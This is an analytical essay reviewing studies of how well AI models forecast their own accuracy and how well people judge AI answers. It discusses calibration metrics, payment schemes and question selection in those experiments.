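For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and 15 models to predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions came from studies published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web. Each expert answered questions in their own subfield, and three quarters of the experts had doctorates. Experts and models rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence, the difficulty of the question, and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

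Experts got about 20% of the questions right, and the models got between 14% and 26%. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on questions they considered very feasible to answer without one. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how feasible they rated a question, and they often gave wrong predictions a confidence rating of 4 or 5.

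The 80% figure probably comes from a small part of the data. If experts were right at least 5% of the time at every feasibility level, an overall accuracy of 20% means they gave the top rating to at most a fifth of the questions. Sehwag and colleagues call the experts' ratings strongly calibrated, but ratings from 1 to 5 aren't probabilities. As with the quiz, the ratings show that the experts could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

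Models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as easier or more feasible, even though nobody had asked the experts to forecast an AI's success. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, human difficulty predicted ChatGPT's accuracy on school maths much less well, perhaps because it partly reflected what adults had forgotten. An expert who says that a result follows from established principles is describing the problem itself, and a model can use those principles too.

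### Forecasts before the attempt

Whereas the ratings in *SciPredict* accompanied an answer, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* asked models to estimate their percentage chance of success before they attempted each programming task, and warned them that failure would be very costly. All of them still overestimated their success, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this test because a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its estimate.

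In a second experiment, models accepted or declined nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a faulty one cost $1, and each model could solve half of the tasks. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero.

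Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates already separated solvable from unsolvable tasks to some extent, and this ability, measured by AUC, didn't improve with this experience. The model earned more because it became more selective. The models' choices were largely consistent with their stated probabilities, so the bad decisions came mainly from inflated estimates. Someone deciding whether to give a model a task can therefore get a biased forecast by asking the model.

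Models didn't reliably correct their forecasts as they worked on a task. On longer programming tasks, ten models gave a new estimate after every action, up to 70 times. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that could reason before responding did no better than the others.

None of these experiments included people, but the paper cites a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models estimated their own performance on the same trivia and picture questions, before and after answering. The models' estimates were typically about as accurate as people's, or more accurate. This comparison is more direct than the one in *GRACE*, which treated a buzz as a sign of confidence, and its results are less favourable to people.

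A more recent model also overestimated itself on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. After an audit removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each of these, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50% and 0.09 for always forecasting 10%.

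The selection of problems explains some of this overconfidence. If a forecaster makes errors in both directions and keeps only the problems with high forecasts, those problems will include more overestimates than underestimates. This selection effect is unlikely to explain all of the 51-percentage-point gap, especially since the model had almost three weeks and could run several copies of itself in parallel.

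Khaitan and colleagues take the AUC of 0.714 as a useful guide to which problems to try first. But with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.91. Some of the solutions also shared an argument, so there were fewer than nine independent successes and the true uncertainty is larger.

### Confidence inside the model

A model's internal state can contain information about its chances that its stated confidence leaves out. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the numbers inside six open models after they had read a question but before they had produced a single word of the answer. They averaged these numbers separately for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. The difference between the averages gives a direction, w, and each new question gets a score according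 to how far along it the model's state lies:

score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Here h is the model's state after reading the question, and m is the midpoint between the two averages. The researchers learned the direction from trivia questions and then tested it on other subjects.

They compared these scores with two other forecasts. One was the percentage the model gave when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The other came from a separate program trained on the wording of trivia questions and whether the model had answered them correctly. The table shows the AUCs averaged over the six models.

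| Questions | Internal state | Stated confidence | Question wording and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Stated confidence was usually the weakest of the three predictors. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the model's internal state. Nothing predicted success on the maths word problems well, perhaps because success depends on steps the model has not yet taken when it finishes reading the problem.

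Like a human forecaster, the program that used only wording and past results had no access to the model's internal state. Its AUC of 0.81 on trivia shows that someone who has studied a model's record on similar questions can tell a lot from a new question about the model's chances of answering it correctly. But what the program learned carried over poorly to other subjects. Scores based on the internal state did better on those subjects, but they are not probabilities, so a user can't tell from them how often to expect a correct answer.

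### Asking about effort instead

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to predict its mistakes. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including effort, ability and pleasantness. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted mistakes better than confidence did. Effort ratings worked best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability ratings were more useful on factual recall tasks.

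The best rating for each model had an AUC about 8 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence did on the standard tasks, and about 7 to 9 points higher on the hard tasks. These gains are probably somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results. Confidence was one of the seven, so the gain could never be negative.

The researchers also report that effort was better calibrated than confidence, but this result is harder to interpret. A model that rates its effort at 8 out of 10 has not claimed a 20% chance of being right, so they had to convert effort ratings into stand-in probabilities. The smaller calibration error for effort may therefore partly reflect where the ratings fall on the scale.

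Those ratings came after the answers. In a further test, six models reflected on their confidence, effort, ability or all three before deciding whether to answer hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% after reflecting on confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.0% after reflecting on effort. Its ratings before answering contained useful information, but it seldom declined when they were low.

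### Confidence stated by recent models

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from 2025 and 2026 to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

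A human volunteer had a Brier score of 0.105 on the same questions, almost level with the best models. But the volunteer was less accurate, at 70.5% compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and accuracy affects the Brier score. Someone who gave every answer a probability equal to their overall accuracy would score 0.208 at the volunteer's accuracy and 0.143 at Gemini's. The volunteer's actual score was half of 0.208, while Gemini's was only 28% below 0.143. By this measure, the volunteer was considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

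One volunteer can't represent people in general. This one also had internet access and a minute per question, and finding or not finding the right page is a strong clue to whether one's answer is correct. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the volunteer's accuracies in the four equally large categories average 66%, not 70.5%. Using 66% would make the volunteer's advantage slightly larger.

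*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5's stated confidence was close to its accuracy on the clean questions, and it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98% in both conditions, but only about 82% of its answers were right. All 123 of its clean answers, including the 21 wrong ones, came with a confidence of at least 90%, so a user who checked only the answers below 90% would have caught none of the mistakes.

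## How timing, scale, payment and choice of questions shape the result

A model's ratings of its own answers predict its mistakes better or worse depending partly on whether researchers ask about confidence or effort. People's estimates of an AI's accuracy also depend on how researchers ask for them, and the main studies asked in very different ways.

| Study | What people had seen | Own answer first? | What they estimated | Feedback | Payment |
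|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, multiple choice | Question and the model's explanation | No, afterwards | Probability that the answer is right | None | $8 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, trivia | Question and the model's explanation | Never | Probability that the answer is right | None | $5 |
| Kelly and colleagues | Questions, but not the AI's answers | Yes | Score out of 12 | True scores, for two thirds of people | $7 plus up to $2 for accuracy |
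| Vafa and colleagues | Question, then the model's answer to another one | No | Probability, before and after | The one other answer | $2.50 |
| Carlini | Question and the right answer | No | Probability | A score | None |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, first part | Question | Yes | Percentage chance | None | Up to 10 cents per forecast for accuracy |

Carlini's players saw the right answer, such as "Paris", beside the question, so they only had to judge GPT-4. Participants in the other studies had to judge the AI without knowing the right answer.

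Any two of these studies differ in several ways, so nobody can trace a difference in their results to a single design choice. Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence, but most of them did not ask people how likely an AI's answer was to be right.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people follow wrong advice less often if they have to think first. They showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, with an explanation. The AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing a different one.

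Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. In three other designs, participants decided first and could then change their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the other three designs, the figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases.

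Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the benefit was not specific to answering first. Accuracy over all the questions was 57% in these designs, nearly the same as the 56% when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. People in the three designs had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that when it was right, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

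People who answered before seeing the AI's suggestions rated their trust in them at 3.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.91 for people who saw the suggestions at once, a difference that was not significant. People can evidently follow an AI less without saying that they trust it much less. So answering first might not change probability ratings as much as it changed choices, though a single question measures trust only roughly.

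When people rate a single answer, having their own answer helps, because agreement between two partly informed sources suggests that the answer is right. A rough calculation shows how much this could have helped the people who rated GPT-3.5. Suppose they would have scored 35% without help, as non-experts did on similar questions, and their mistakes were independent of GPT-3.5's. When GPT-3.5 was right, they would have picked its answer 35% of the time. When it was wrong, they would have picked the same wrong option about 22% of the time (a third of the remaining 65%). If they had used only this clue, rating the answers they agreed with higher than the others, their AUC would have been 0.57.

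This is only slightly below the 0.589 that participants achieved by reading the explanations. Combining the two clues might have raised the figure somewhat, but people and models often choose the same tempting wrong answer, which makes agreement less informative. Answering before reading the explanation would probably have affected the average rating more. Under the same assumptions, people would have disagreed with GPT-3.5 on 71% of the questions before reading its explanation, whereas participants who answered afterwards disagreed only 18% of the time.

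### Single probabilities and total scores

Kelly and colleagues asked people to predict a score out of 12, while Steyvers and colleagues asked about one answer at a time. People who give each of their own 12 answers a 75% chance of being right don't necessarily predict a score of 9, even though those chances imply it.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, had 80 students at the University of Konstanz choose between two answers to questions such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. After each choice, the students stated their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, their average confidence in single answers was 66.7% but only 52.9% of the answers were right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points. But their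 estimates of the total were only about one question too low, which implies an accuracy of about 51%.

According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, this happens because people judge a single answer by what they know about the subject but estimate their total number of correct answers from how they usually do on quizzes. At the end of the experiment, the students also estimated what percentage of their answers at each confidence level had been right. They said 93% for answers they had called certain and 64% for answers they had rated between 71% and 80%. These estimates cast doubt on the assumption behind calibration scores that someone who gives a rating of 75% expects three in four such answers to be right.

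In a second experiment, the researchers told 97 new students, orally and in writing, that X% of the answers they rated at X% should be right. The students were still overconfident on general-knowledge questions, by 14.4 points if they used a scale from 0 to 100% and by 16.4 points if their scale started at 50%.

If the same difference applied to judgements of AI, someone who gave 12 of its answers an average 80% chance of being correct might predict a total score of fewer than 8, not 9.6. Researchers who asked for totals would then find less overestimation than researchers who asked about single answers, even if their participants thought equally well of the AI. But the explanation depends on memories of past quizzes. Most people in January 2023 had no memories of an AI's scores, so the difference could be smaller for AI, or go the other way.

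### Payment

Steyvers et al. and Vafa et al. paid flat fees, so careful participants earned no more than careless ones. Paying by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports, should fix this, but in practice it can distort what participants report.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, a widely used version of the Brier score that pays in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in money. When a rule pays money directly, people who dislike risk may report probabilities closer to 50% to avoid a very low payment. With a fixed prize, people get the best chance of winning by reporting what they believe, even if they dislike risk.

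The researchers told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn had been selected instead of a blue one, and asked them to report that chance. The right report was therefore known, which is never the case with people's opinions of an AI. A student who reported q had a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red, and of 1 − q² if it was blue. These are the chances when red has a probability of 0.8:

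| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report is best, but reporting 0.7 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents, and gives a much better result if the urn turns out to be blue. Students who saw such figures often gave false reports, which tended to be closer to 50% than the truthful answer was. When Danz and colleagues withheld the figures, false reports were much rarer and did not tend either toward 50% or away from it. When students learned the figures gradually from feedback, false reports started at the same low rate and rose to the level of the group that had seen the figures from the start. The students had therefore understood the task, but misreported because of the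 details of the payment.

The working paper *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) reports an error rate above 40% under full information, with only 15% of participants consistently reporting the truth. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it rechecks the analysis using the original data rather than running a new experiment.

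A bias like this can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women about their rank in a competition. They found the same difference only when participants didn't see the payment figures.

In a study of AI, people would look better calibrated than they are if they reported probabilities closer to 50% than they believed. Suppose someone believes that GPT-3.5's answers have an 80% chance of being right, but reports 70%. If the model's accuracy is 55%, they appear to overestimate it by 15 points instead of 25. The main rating study paid flat fees, which rules out this distortion. Dreyfuss and Raux did pay for accuracy, but 43% of their participants' forecasts for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, so any pull towards 50% was weak there.

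Payment still has advantages. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rules that reward honesty worked better than rules that don't, and paid reports were better than unpaid ones. But the advantage may not always justify the complexity. In an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, described in the blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, theoretically better methods did not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions. A sensible compromise is to pay for accuracy and tell participants that honest reports earn the most, but leave out the table of payoffs.

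The goal of a prize also has to be clear. Gigerenzer and colleagues promised some students 20 German marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance, without saying what "best" meant. The prize increased students' overconfidence by an average of 3.6 points. The researchers suspect that some students tried to get more answers right, which raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Warning students that people tend to be overconfident made no measurable difference.

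When people are paid a bonus for accurately predicting an AI's score, their best estimate depends on how the bonus is calculated. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 60% chance of getting all 12 questions right and a 40% chance of getting 6. If the bonus shrinks in proportion to the distance between estimate and score, the best estimate is 12. If it shrinks in proportion to the squared distance, the best estimate is 9.6. Few people's beliefs are this lopsided, but the example shows that knowing people were paid for accuracy is not enough to interpret their estimates.

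### How hard questions can create overconfidence

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that researchers can create overconfidence through the questions they choose. A German who doesn't know which of two cities is larger might guess the one with a football team in the top national league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time, so 91% confidence is correct for such pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers favor questions on which the obvious clue misleads, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is). On a set of such questions, 91% confidence is much too high, even though the person has correctly judged how reliable the clue usually is.

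To test this, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked the Konstanz students about all 300 pairs. The students got 71.7% right with an average confidence of 70.8%. Their overconfidence had disappeared. (Their estimates of the total were now about 9 out of 50 too low, presumably because they expected the questions to be as tricky as in an ordinary quiz.)

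The city questions were also easier than the general-knowledge questions, which might explain why students were less overconfident on them. The researchers therefore picked 50 city questions that students had found as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and on these the students were overconfident again. Picking questions on which people did badly will almost always make their confidence look too high, so this check is less independent than it seems, though that is close to the researchers' own point. In the second experiment, which used a new random sample of cities, students were overconfident by 3.7 points on one scale and 1.8 on the other, so random sampling removed most of the overconfidence but perhaps not all of it.

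### Could the choice of questions explain the ratings of AI?

The same objection applies to the study by Steyvers and colleagues, who chose questions spread about evenly across the range of the models' confidence. The models were confident about most questions, so low-confidence questions made up a far larger share of the study than they would have in a random sample.

Picking a larger share of doubtful answers hurts people's calibration but not the model's. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 in half its answers and 0.5 in the rest. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart but knows that 70% of all the answers are right gives every answer 0.7. Both the model and the reader have an ECE of zero. Now suppose a researcher picks four doubtful answers for every confident one. The model is still perfectly calibrated because 90% of the confident answers and 50% of the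 doubtful ones are right. But only 58% of the sample is right, so the reader now has an ECE of 0.12 despite judging exactly as before.

Suppose a person knows how accurate the model is on the full set of questions and gives every answer that rating. Because all the ratings are the same, the person's expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference between that accuracy and the model's accuracy on the questions the person rated. This difference is an estimate of how much of the measured error could come from the choice of questions.

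| Model | Accuracy on the full set | Accuracy on the chosen questions | ECE of the constant rating | ECE of participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 55% | 0.08 | 0.264 |
| PaLM 2 | 51% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 63% | 0.22 | 0.165 |

The full set has 14,042 questions for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 5,000 for GPT-4o mini. In the first two experiments, the multiple-choice questions participants saw were slightly harder for the models than the full set, with accuracies of 52% and 47%. With these accuracies, the first two constant-rating errors rise to 0.11 and 0.04, still far below the errors from participants' ratings.

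For trivia, the choice of questions could explain the whole error. The constant rating does worse than the participants did, and their average rating can't have been much above 79%, which is below GPT-4o mini's 85% accuracy on the full set. If they had given the same ratings to a random sample of questions, they would have underestimated the model. They might have rated easier questions higher, but the trivia result is still poor evidence that people overestimate AI in ordinary use.

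For the multiple-choice questions, oversampling doubtful answers explains much less. Participants' average ratings were about 73% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and 67% to 79% for PaLM 2. Even compared with accuracy on the full set, these ratings are about 10 to 18 points too high for GPT-3.5 and 16 to 28 points too high for PaLM 2.

However, the full set was also selected. Students compiled its questions from online material for exams such as the GRE, for applicants to US graduate schools, and the USMLE, for doctors. Few people form their opinion of a chatbot by asking it such questions. If a chatbot got 80% of someone's everyday questions right, and that person rated every answer in the study at 80%, their ECE would be 0.25 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for PaLM 2, almost exactly what the participants' ratings produced. So the calculation rules out one form of selection as the main cause, but not the choice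 of exam questions.

Participants could see that the questions were difficult, and most expected to get fewer than half of them right themselves, so a careful reader might have lowered their ratings. It is less clear that they should have, because ChatGPT did as well on hard school maths questions as on easy ones in Dreyfuss and Raux's study.

The overestimation is real even though the questions were selected. Someone who asks GPT-3.5 for help with a medical exam needs to know how accurate it is on medical exams, not on everyday questions. But the selection does limit how far the 26-point figure applies to other questions.

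### Why discrimination is less affected

The choice of questions is a smaller problem for the finding that people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, because changing the share of right answers doesn't change the AUC as long as the right and wrong answers remain typical of their kind.

Choosing questions by the model's confidence changes which right and wrong answers are in the set, so it can also change the AUC. The model's own AUC went from 0.78 on the full set to 0.751 on the chosen questions for GPT-3.5, from 0.73 to 0.746 for PaLM 2, and from 0.85 to 0.781 for GPT-4o mini. The largest change was a drop of 0.07. Participants' AUCs were all about 0.6. They might have been higher on a random sample, if explanations of easy answers are recognisably better, but they would have had to rise by well over 0.1 to match the model's.

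### A design that avoids the problem

To measure how much people overestimate an AI, researchers first have to specify which questions they mean. They could define a set, such as the factual questions people ask a chatbot in a given month, and sample from it at random, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did with cities. Separate samples of everyday questions and exam questions would show whether people adjust their ratings when the AI's accuracy changes.

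With random sampling, participants see fewer wrong answers as models improve, which is probably one reason researchers avoid it. If a model is 85% accurate, a participant who rates 40 answers sees only about 6 wrong ones, compared with 15 if it is 63% accurate. To see 15 wrong answers, the participant would have to rate about 100 answers at 85% accuracy and 300 at 95%.

One way around this is to oversample doubtful answers and correct for it afterwards. If low-confidence answers make up 10% of the full set but 40% of the sample, each of their ratings should be given a weight of 0.25, and each rating of the remaining answers a weight of 1.5. Steyvers and colleagues have published their data, so others could make this correction without a new experiment. The correction assumes that people would give an answer the same rating whatever else they had read. That may not hold, because a run of doubtful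 explanations could make someone more suspicious of the next one.

A new experiment could test the other choices at the same time. Half of the participants would give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the rest would rate the AI's answer first. Within each group, half would receive a flat fee and the rest would receive a bonus for accuracy, without a table of payoffs. At the end, everyone would estimate how many of the AI's answers had been right. Comparing that estimate with the average of their ratings of single answers would show whether people judge an AI more cautiously as a whole than one answer at a time, as the Konstanz students did when judging their own answers.
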